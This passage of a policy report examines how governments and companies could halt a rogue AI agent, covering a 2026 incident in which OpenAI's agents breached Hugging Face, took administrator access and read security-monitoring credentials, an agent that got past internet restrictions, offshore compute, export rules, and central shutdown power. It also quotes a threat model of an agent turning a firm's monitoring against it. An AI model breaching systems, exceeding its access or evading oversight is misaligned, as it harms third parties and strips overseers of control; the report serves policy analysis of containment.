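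These arrangements could help in a halt because the utility and the operator already know whom to call. But the operator chooses which jobs to postpone, normally the least urgent, and would stop the rogue agent's job only if it knew which job that was. Cutting a quarter of the load for three hours would also leave the other three quarters running.

### The Trickbot takedown

Companies have acted together against criminal networks. In 2020 Microsoft organized a group to fight Trickbot, malicious software that had infected more than a million computers and that ransomware gangs used to get into their victims' systems. The group included the banks' information-sharing center, the telecom carrier Lumen and several security firms.

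On 6 October Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia. The judge allowed it to disable the servers that controlled the network and to block the operators from renting new ones. Microsoft announced the operation on 12 October. By 18 October the group had disabled 62 of the 69 servers it had first identified. The operators had meanwhile tried to add 59 more, and the group had disabled all but one. In total, it had disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94%, within twelve days of the lawsuit. Microsoft said it could find a new server, work out the legal route and have the hosting company shut it down in under three hours.

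This was fast for a group of companies working across many countries, but they had chosen the target and gathered the evidence beforehand. Microsoft requested the court order itself but still needed a judge to grant it. The operators rebuilt from the remaining servers and kept using Trickbot until early 2022. An AI agent could presumably replace lost servers faster than they did.

### Nine days in July

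| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 8 July | The main attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | Another internal alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
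| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days after 11 July, and OpenAI identified its agents four days later. The whole delay was twelve days if counted from 8 July, when the main part of the attack began according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face responded without waiting for OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the attack, closed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company also told law enforcement. But it did not know which AI model was behind the attack, so it could only protect its own systems. Stopping the agents at their source required knowing that OpenAI was running them.

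On 17 July OpenAI was in contact with Hugging Face, which it had approached to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Hugging Face had by then announced that it had dealt with the intrusion, but its successful defense had not ended the danger at OpenAI.

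The organizations that help companies coordinate seem to have played little part. Neither company's July statement mentions CISA or an information-sharing center. OpenAI (2026) says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. The discovery came about a week after the attack peaked. The best chance to stop the agents came on 27 June, when the decision belonged to a few people at one company and required no coordination with other companies.

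### The companies' own pauses

After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model that had done most of the damage, and barred its researchers from using it. In August the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on models it was preparing to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*.

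A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models. It set no end date but said training would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. An Associated Press report that month instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer. A foreign government might have wondered which danger OpenAI was responding to.

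Anthropic disclosed similar problems on 30 July, when it said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Outsiders checked parts of the July incident. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI confirm what the models had done in OpenAI's network and at Hugging Face. OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. But it limited their study to 7–13 July. That period ended a week before OpenAI identified its agents, so the two organisations did not assess how OpenAI found and stopped them.

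Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word that they have paused. OpenAI said it was regularly briefing a committee of its board on the new controls, which provides some check, but a competitor or another government could not rely on it. As after the June order to Anthropic, the chips could presumably be used for other work during the pauses.

Outside verification of a halt may improve. Dario Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", as Giella reports. An evaluator with that access could confirm that a training run had stopped, if the company let the evaluator see the machines and share the findings.

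### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on advanced AI with six chief executives: Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It covers internal controls at each company, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The Associated Press notes that the accord does not rule out regulation, while Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

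The accord would help most before an emergency. An auditor might have questioned the 27 June decision to let OpenAI's test continue. However, the reported terms concern how each company supervises its own models. They do not commit Google to act when Anthropic finds something wrong, or set a deadline for stopping.

Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave did not sign. By this report's earlier tally, they hold about 49% of the AI compute of the seven largest identified American owners, and Google, Meta and xAI hold the rest. OpenAI signed, but if a copy of one of its models escaped to another customer's account at Oracle, Oracle would have to deal with it.

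### The November outages

Four large American organisations had serious failures within six days in November 2026, and many people suspected an attack. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, lists them:

- Microsoft's email and other services failed worldwide from 12 November, and took more than 24 hours to recover fully.
- On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures at every US airport for about four hours.
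- A software bug at JPMorgan Chase led to online banking delays at several major banks.
- The National Security Agency's classified internal network went offline.

*Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the House hearing on 18 November that the failures were not an orchestrated attack by a foreign actor. The FBI's deputy director said there was no sign of malicious activity. Mullin was "98 percent confident" that adversaries had not hacked the systems, although he had earlier said on television that AI might be to blame. The FAA's administrator saw "zero evidence" of a link to AI, according to *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

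Several members of Congress suspected an indirect link between AI and the outages. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI is finding software flaws so quickly that companies have to patch many systems at once, which those systems can't withstand. Clayton agreed that the pace of patching had increased but did not attribute this to flaws found by AI. The known causes fit Warner's explanation only loosely. Microsoft blamed a defect in a July fix that had gone unnoticed for months, and the FAA's trouble appeared while a contractor was installing a router. Outages may not have been much more common than usual, either. A CISA official told a conference that they were up only "a little bit" that week on the previous 52 weeks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026).

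The outages barely tested coordination between companies, because each organisation was repairing its own system. They showed that few mechanisms exist for examining several failures together. Hanson reports that no federal agency has published a joint account of the outages. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created to investigate serious incidents, has had no members since January 2025, and even when it had members it could not compel anyone to testify. A bipartisan bill introduced on 17 November, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a new investigations board inside CISA.

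The administration's immediate response was to plan a telephone call asking companies to warn customers before large updates. Mullin said "we're not pressuring the industry to do it". CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, wanted systems that can withstand disruption whatever its cause, according to *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026).

Microsoft's failure also shows a risk of partial halts. About 14% of the capacity in its gateway servers was already offline when traffic surged. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, until more than 80% had failed. If cloud companies suddenly shut down several regions to contain an agent, their customers' work might overload the remaining regions in the same way.

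The FAA's order halted private companies' operations nationwide. Airlines obeyed at once because the agency runs air traffic control and everyone already accepted that it could close the airspace. Its engineers then blocked the two sites that were flooding the network and disabled a function on more than 60 other routers. No American agency has a comparable position over data centers.

### Whether companies would stop together

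The people who run a system know how to stop it with the least damage, and they can act on a suspicion that would not satisfy a court. OpenAI's September pause included models still in training, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover. A company that stops its own work also has no order to dispute, whereas Anthropic spent part of the evening of 12 June arguing with the Commerce Secretary.

Contracts can also replace legal authority over customers. Cloud companies generally reserve the right to suspend a customer who breaks their rules. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Google and Apple removed Parler, a social network that some rioters had used, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it after about a day's notice. All three acted within three days of one another without a government order, and a federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. If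 the rogue agent were renting servers from Amazon under a false name, Amazon could suspend the account in the same way, probably much faster.

But Parler was a small customer, and cutting it off cost these companies little. Stopping a leading model or a cloud region would cost far more, and the first company to do it might lose customers to those that waited. Rivals that agreed to stop together might also worry about antitrust law. A section of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for medical supplies in the Covid-19 pandemic, but the agreement took effect only in August 2020, five months after the national emergency began. Officials and companies would have to sign an agreement in advance to use it for a halt lasting hours.

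Companies also have reasons to keep an incident quiet. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Such investigations may uncover facts that a voluntary report leaves out, but a lawyer at the next company to have an incident could cite the investigations as a reason to say nothing until the facts are clear. Hugging Face disclosed its breach while it was still investigating, and without that disclosure OpenAI might have taken even longer to make its own.

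A voluntary halt also takes effect only at the companies that take part. Parler was back online by mid-February 2021 with a smaller hosting company. A person had to arrange that move, and it took about five weeks. An AI agent with stolen money and a copy of its own weights could open an account at a small cloud company that belongs to no information-sharing center, and the larger firms might have no contact there.

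## Compute beyond either government's reach

A halt confined to Chinese territory would miss roughly a quarter of the computing power that Chinese AI firms use, because they rent it abroad. A halt confined to American territory would miss between 7% and 29% of the capacity that American companies operate. Neither would reliably stop the chips smuggled into China. Washington has more influence than Beijing over some of the machines that Chinese firms rent, but most of that influence takes months to have an effect.

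| Compute | Estimated size | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad by Chinese firms | About 24% of China's total at the end of 2026 | The foreign operator or landlord |
| Smuggled chips in China | Between 10,000 and several hundred thousand entered in 2024 | Whoever holds them |
| American operators' data centers abroad | 7–29% of the capacity they operate | The operator, often from the United States |
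| Downloaded models on private machines | No estimate | The machine's owner |

### How Chinese firms rent chips abroad

Much Chinese compute is offshore because of American export rules. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced AI chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China. The rule did not expressly cover renting, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the chips.

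People in the data-center industry told Caijing (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, 2026) that many Chinese firms now train their models abroad and run them at home. In the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore, customers had signed up for less than 400 megawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2023 and more than 2,300 megawatts by 2026. Those figures include ordinary data centers and customers from every country.

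Who holds the switch depends on the contract:

- A Chinese firm can rent chips as a service. The foreign operator owns and runs the chips, and the Chinese firm uses them over the internet, sometimes under a contract lasting several years, according to the Syrian news agency SANA (2026), relaying Australia's ABC. The operator can suspend the account.
- It can lease capacity in a data center, directly from the developer or through an intermediary. The landlord normally controls the electricity and the doors, but may not control the machines.
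- It can run its own site. Alibaba Cloud has six data centers in Malaysia and opened the latest on 19 November, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Alibaba's engineers control the servers there, and a Malaysian utility supplies the power.

A single lease can involve several governments. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the British company Nscale has leases with ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese customers. Tencent is to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. If an agent were running on that cluster, the parties who could stop it would be a British operator, an Indonesian utility and a Chinese customer, but Beijing could give orders only to the customer.

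Chinese officials could often stop a Chinese company's overseas computing job by contacting the company at home. If a ByteDance training run in Malaysia went wrong, officials could call ByteDance in Beijing, and its engineers could end the job remotely. But if an AI agent had taken over ByteDance's credentials, only the data center's operator could lock it out. Cutting China's international internet links would make things worse, because the machines in Malaysia would keep running and ByteDance's engineers would lose their connection to them.

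### The scale of offshore compute

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that remote access to foreign data centers would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027. Three quarters of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. According to iG, the institute said this rented compute is hard to measure because cloud companies and developers rarely say who their customers are or how much each one uses.

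ChinaTalk's estimate is 2.8 million H100e. If 24% of that compute were abroad, Chinese firms would be renting roughly 670,000 H100e there, some 500,000 of them in Southeast Asia, which is nearly as much compute as xAI owned at the end of 2025. Across ChinaTalk's full range, the amount rented abroad would be about 430,000 to 1.15 million H100e.

The share matters more for training models than for running them. In November Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using GB300 chips in Thailand to train its models. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed politicizing technology and trade, according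 to Caijing. If Kratsios is right, no Chinese grid company or carrier could have disconnected the machines that trained one of China's most capable models.

Some of this compute is not yet online. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports, citing The New York Times, that a Malaysian data center called A201 is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, mainly to supply a Chinese technology giant. People familiar with the matter told Reuters on 12 November that several Chinese companies, expecting Washington to tighten the rules, were trying to reserve capacity abroad first (republished in Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026).

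### The November rule

Four days later, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), introduces two licence requirements, only one of which exempts American companies.

A worldwide rule requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced American chips to get a licence if they know the chips are for a data center that will provide a large amount of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, at one site or across linked sites, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*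 (2026), the law firm WilmerHale considers this threshold notably low and notes that American operators get no exception.

The other requirement applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Advanced chips going to these countries need a licence regardless of their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore keep shipping chips to its own Malaysian data centers without a licence, but it would need one if it knew that a site there would rent more than the equivalent of 750 H100s to ByteDance.

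The worldwide requirement doesn't cover systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers and social media companies. A large cluster that ranks videos for ByteDance could remain in Malaysia without a licence, and its chips would be as useful to a rogue agent as any others.

The rule can also cover chips already in place. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data center starts providing restricted amounts of compute to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs permission even though the hardware has not moved. The bureau treats the change of use as a transfer. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions".

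That penalty works by denying the operator more chips, so a data center willing to give up future American hardware could keep its Chinese customers for as long as its existing chips lasted. The penalty's legal basis could also be challenged, because the bureau used to treat cloud computing as outside its rules and had supported the remote-access bill that the House passed in January. The Senate has not acted on that bill.

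The bureau also says that the 2023 rule already imposed part of the ban, covering chips for a data center where a Chinese company used more than half the compute, and that violators should report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the bureau's claims about earlier deployments as contestable. An operator worried about past violations may be less willing to tell American officials which Chinese customer is using which machines, information they would need in an emergency.

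In other ways the rule should make a halt easier. Exporters now have to find out from foreign data centers whether Chinese companies own or control any of their customers. If a data center won't say, the rule treats the exporter as knowing that the chips are for a restricted use. Over time this should give suppliers, and through them Washington, better records of who rents what. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give the Malaysian government its own records.

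The bureau can also notify individual companies by letter that they need a licence for particular items. It sent Anthropic such a letter in June, and the models went offline within five hours of its arrival. A foreign operator that depends on Nvidia might comply as quickly. However, this power covers exports and transfers, and a lawyer could argue that continuing to serve an existing customer is neither.

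Host governments have not yet settled their response. Singapore was reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower standing under American export controls. That threat may make them more cooperative with American requests in an emergency, or more resentful.

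### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company whose affiliates run data centers in Malaysia, suggests that the export-control system works slowly. American authorities suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia chips. The company denies illegally diverting chips to China, and neither department had announced charges by 17 November, when the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) set out the history of the case.

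The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection.

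The bureau cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, but the bureau did not name the products or the intended recipients. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and reportedly obtains computing capacity for it in Southeast Asia. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

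Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). If each chip, with its share of the server, cost about $45,000, that would be around 100,000 chips. The company's place on the Entity List makes it very hard for it to buy more and may cut off spare parts. But the listing doesn't require anyone to switch off the chips Megaspeed already has, so the authorities could not have used it to stop them within a day.

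Finding the right person could also have been a problem. Tan Yong Pong is the sole director of both Megaspeed and its parent, Swiftdata. He signed a statement that Megaspeed issued on 12 November, but his whereabouts were unclear later that month. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address, they found an interior design firm. The technicians at the Malaysian sites were presumably easier to reach for anyone who had their contact details.

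### Smuggled chips in China

Gray-market compute consists of chips obtained or used outside licensed channels. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there is little evidence of smuggling to count except court cases, resale listings and press reports.

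The Financial Times used a different method in July 2025. It concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $60,000 a chip, that would be about 17,000 chips, or 67,000 over a year at the same rate. The annual figure is within the other range, but it is based only on sales that reporters could document.

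Prosecutions give a lower limit on the scale of chip smuggling. The Justice Department says it has charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". It has not said how many of the chips arrived or where they are now. American agents can seize a shipment at an airport, but they cannot search server rooms in China.

Working backward from electricity use would not help much either. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. The error in the total could therefore easily be larger than the smuggled part. The Chinese authorities have better data, but their record with covert cryptocurrency mining after 2021 suggests that they would also miss many small sites.

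Legal sales would be easier to trace. Licensing records released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted sales of its H200 chip to China. Had the chips arrived, both governments would have known who bought them. The argument against the sales, that they would have given Chinese developers much more compute, may well be stronger, but export limits probably push some buyers toward chips that nobody can find in an emergency.

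Tracking may narrow the gap for new chips. Nvidia announced in November that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. Washington had reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location.

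A check on an overseas provider could show that chips had left a data center in Johor, but not which building in China they went to. It would also miss chips smuggled in earlier years. Chips could report their location to an American company, but China's internet regulator suspected Nvidia's chips of doing this when it summoned the company in 2025. Beijing might therefore order firms to disable the feature, even though it could help Beijing find a rogue system.

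### American data centers abroad

A government can also reach a foreign data center through the company that runs it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, compiled a registry of 775 existing and planned data-center projects outside the United States to see how often this is possible. They searched 193 countries with an AI search tool and found projects in 123. They then checked every entry by hand, recording the operator's nationality and the size of the investment. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024.

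American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value, which Richardson and colleagues use as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value and almost none of the AI value, though public information about Chinese investment is scarce. Richardson and colleagues could not find an operator for 36% of the value, often because the project was still in planning.

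Richardson and colleagues combine this with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's data-center capacity is in the United States. If American companies also run 48% of the rest, Washington has some legal claim over 76% of the world total. In that case, 22 of those 76 points, or 29% of the capacity American companies operate, would be abroad, beyond the reach of a halt limited to American territory.

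The share abroad may be much smaller for AI chips. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States hosts 75% of AI supercomputing performance, China 15%, and other countries 10%. If American companies operated 56% of that 10%, only about 7% of their AI compute would be abroad. Neither figure is reliable, because the higher one covers ordinary data centers as well as AI and the lower one leaves out smaller systems.

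The legal claim rests on the principle that a state may regulate its own nationals, including its companies, wherever they act. The United States already applies this principle to data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider must hand over data covered by an American court order even if the data is stored in another country. The host country also has a claim because the data center is on its territory. Richardson and colleagues think a claim over computing, like one over data, would need negotiation with the host.

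Operators can act quickly across borders. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft needed no one's help in India. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A halt aimed at a single rogue agent would probably meet less resistance, but one that took an Indian bank offline could well be challenged in the same court.

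A host government can also order a company to keep going. In 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American engineering company, to deliver its compressors anyway, and it did. Washington then blacklisted the subsidiary but dropped the ban within months. Most governments would share Washington's interest in stopping a dangerous AI system, whereas they would not want to stop a pipeline they had paid for. They might still object if Washington decided which of their data centers to shut down and told them afterwards.

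This route does not work inside China, where foreign firms have to offer cloud services through local partners. The Chinese company 21Vianet operates Microsoft's Azure cloud there, and Chinese firms also operate Amazon's. Beijing can therefore give orders directly to the operators of these American-branded data centers, while Washington would have to ask Microsoft to persuade its partner.

### Washington's advantage in Southeast Asia

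Suppose the rogue agent has spread to a cluster in Johor that ByteDance rents from a Malaysian company. If ByteDance still controls its account, Beijing can have the agent stopped with one call to ByteDance. If it doesn't, Beijing has no authority over the operator, the building or the utility, and must ask Malaysia for help.

Washington doesn't control these facilities either, but it has more leverage over their operators. They need Nvidia chips, spare parts and licences, so they would take a call from the Commerce Department or Nvidia seriously. Officials could deal with an American operator, such as Oracle, within the United States. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires a foreign threat, would also be easier to use here than in a purely domestic emergency.

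This advantage partly follows from American policy. Since 2023 the export rules have kept the best chips out of Chinese-owned data centers everywhere, so Chinese firms have rented the chips from operators in countries friendlier to Washington. If the November rule works, Chinese firms will rent less American hardware, and Washington will lose influence over their compute as they move to Huawei's chips or to operators willing to risk the blacklist. Beijing would gain reach over any work that moved to China. In a loss-of-control emergency, both countries may therefore be better off if some Chinese training stays in Johor, provided that someone has arranged in advance whom to contact.

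Malaysia has more direct power over this cluster than either Beijing or Washington. Its police can enter the building, and its main electricity company, whose largest investor is the state, can cut off the power. If only Beijing and Washington agreed to a halt, the agreement would not include the government best able to carry it out.

### Downloaded models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. China's strongest recent examples are GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Caijing, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fit in the memory of about 35 H100 chips, less than a twentieth of the November rule's threshold. Smaller models run on a single desktop computer.

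Moonshot can suspend its own service but cannot recall the copies of its models that other people have downloaded, and neither government tracks them. A university in Brazil or a hobbyist in Poland could be running one on unregistered hardware, with no cloud account to suspend. If an agent built on such a model caused harm, investigators would have to trace it from its internet traffic and then ask the local police to visit the machine.

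## Whether central shutdown power makes AI safer

No national order would stop copies of an AI agent on unregistered machines abroad. For compute within its reach, a government must choose between letting one office order a halt and leaving the decision to each company. Central power helps most against an agent that has spread across several companies, if officials learn of the danger in time. When one company could stop the agent alone, waiting for the government mainly adds delay. The arguments on both sides rest on theory and on evidence from other kinds of emergencies.

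### The case for one decision

When companies decide separately whether to shut down their AI compute, any of them may refuse, and each additional company lowers the chance that all will shut down. A central order replaces many judgments about the danger with one. It also gives hesitant managers a justification to offer customers who complain.

Competition can lead companies that decide separately to stay open when both would lose less by halting. Suppose the agent is running at two rival cloud companies and survives unless both halt. If it survives, it does $250 million of damage to each. Halting costs a company $100 million in refunds, and if only one halts, it also loses customers worth $200 million to its rival. A company whose rival halts therefore loses $50 million by staying open and $100 million by halting. If the rival stays open, the company loses $250 million by staying open and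 $550 million by halting. Each company loses less by staying open whatever its rival does, so both stay open and lose $250 million each, when halting together would have cost each $100 million. If both were ordered to halt, neither could choose to stay open.

These figures are invented, and real companies have other reasons to halt, such as lawsuits and their reputations. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026 without an order. The trap probably matters more for a cloud company that hosts the agent than for the developer that built it. Rivals could also escape it by agreeing in advance to halt together, without any new government power. But an order could also bind a small cloud company that never signed the agreement.

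Officials may also hesitate, because a government that thinks it is in a race with another country has a reason not to halt first.

### One office as a target

An attacker who could forge orders from a central office could switch off a large part of a country's AI compute. An uncontrolled agent, though, would more likely want to block a real order. Colgan and colleagues list four ways gentler measures might fail and leave only a power cut: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the agent has turned the firm's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree in time that control has been lost. They describe the four together as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange". If only one office can order a halt, the agent has fewer people to mislead and fewer computers to break into.

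One argument for central power is that a single office is easier to protect. A government can give a few officials separate telephones and secret codes, as it does for nuclear forces, while a small cloud company could not afford the same precautions. These precautions work well against forgery but less well against deception, because a secure telephone does not protect an official from a convincing false report.

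The safety of a shutdown power also depends on its form. Carnegie Endowment's *Government Intervention in Extremis*, a paper on government takeovers of cloud providers, warns that intruders could use a government's means of access if it is not secured. A right to telephone Amazon and order a shutdown is therefore safer than a government switch wired into Amazon's data centers. Amazon's engineers can also check that a telephone order is genuine.

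Governments may use shutdown power for political ends. Chinese authorities cut off Xinjiang's internet to control unrest. A federal judge found the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was likely unlawful retaliation for speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. Several of the business founders and lawyers interviewed for the article wanted a legal off switch but disagreed about who should hold it. One of them, Ryoji Morii, thought officials could abuse the power if it were concentrated, but that it would be useless in a crisis if it were scattered.

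The risk of abuse is not a decisive argument against central shutdown power in the United States, because officials already have powers they can stretch. The Commerce Department used export rules to take Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. A statute with a narrow test would give a court a standard for reviewing the next order. This argument is weaker in China, where a company has little chance of overturning an emergency order in court.

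### Whether bad news travels upward

A central office can act only on what it knows, and people below it may have reasons to withhold information. The SARS epidemic of 2002–03 is an example. The first known patient fell ill in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. In late January, experts sent the provincial health bureau a report on the new disease marked top secret, and for about three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but many of their staff had left for the Lunar New Year holiday.

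Beijing's own figures were wrong as well. On 3 April 2003 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said the capital had 12 SARS cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to two television stations that one army hospital alone had 60, and *Time* magazine published his account. On 20 April the government raised the capital's total from 37 to 339 and dismissed Zhang and the city's mayor. It then built a 1,000-bed hospital in about a week.

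China then built an online system through which hospitals could report infectious diseases directly to the national disease-control center. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local health officials had hospitals report to them first, so the system raised no alarm. The national center learned of the outbreak from notices that had leaked online. On 14 January 2020 the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in private that the situation was severe, but the public warning did not come until six days later.

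The American ride-hailing company Uber was privately owned and still concealed a data breach. In November 2016, hackers told Uber they had taken data on what turned out to be 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and had them sign a statement that they had taken nothing. Ten days before the hackers' message, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating an earlier breach. Uber disclosed the theft only in November 2017, under a new chief executive, and a jury later convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation.

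Uber hid its breach for a year, while SARS went largely unreported for about five months and the Wuhan outbreak for a few weeks. These durations mean little by themselves because successful concealment leaves no record. But the cases show that fear of whoever receives the report can silence both officials and executives. The news came out when somebody outside the chain of command had it, such as a retired surgeon or a new chief executive. Central power does not prevent such disclosures, but a government that also controls the press and punishes leaks removes some of the ways news can get out when an official stays silent.

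A shutdown power could make AI less safe. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, argues in *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) that companies will cooperate less if disclosing a weakness leads to a recall. This prediction is plausible but untested. In the June case, Amazon, not Anthropic, told officials about the weakness, and a company loses less by reporting another company's problem than its own.

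The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies two small incentives to be open about incidents. It would exempt their incident reports from freedom of information laws and require the Department of Homeland Security to consider voluntary disclosure when setting fines. Neither would reassure a company that mainly fears having its product shut down for weeks.

### Two kinds of error

Even a well-informed official can order a halt after a false alarm or fail to order one in a real emergency. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), examines how the arrangement of decision makers affects such mistakes. In their model, each decision maker judges whether a project is worth undertaking and is sometimes wrong. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher one approve it. In a polyarchy, two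 firms judge separately, and a project goes ahead if either accepts it. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects than a hierarchy, and also more bad ones.

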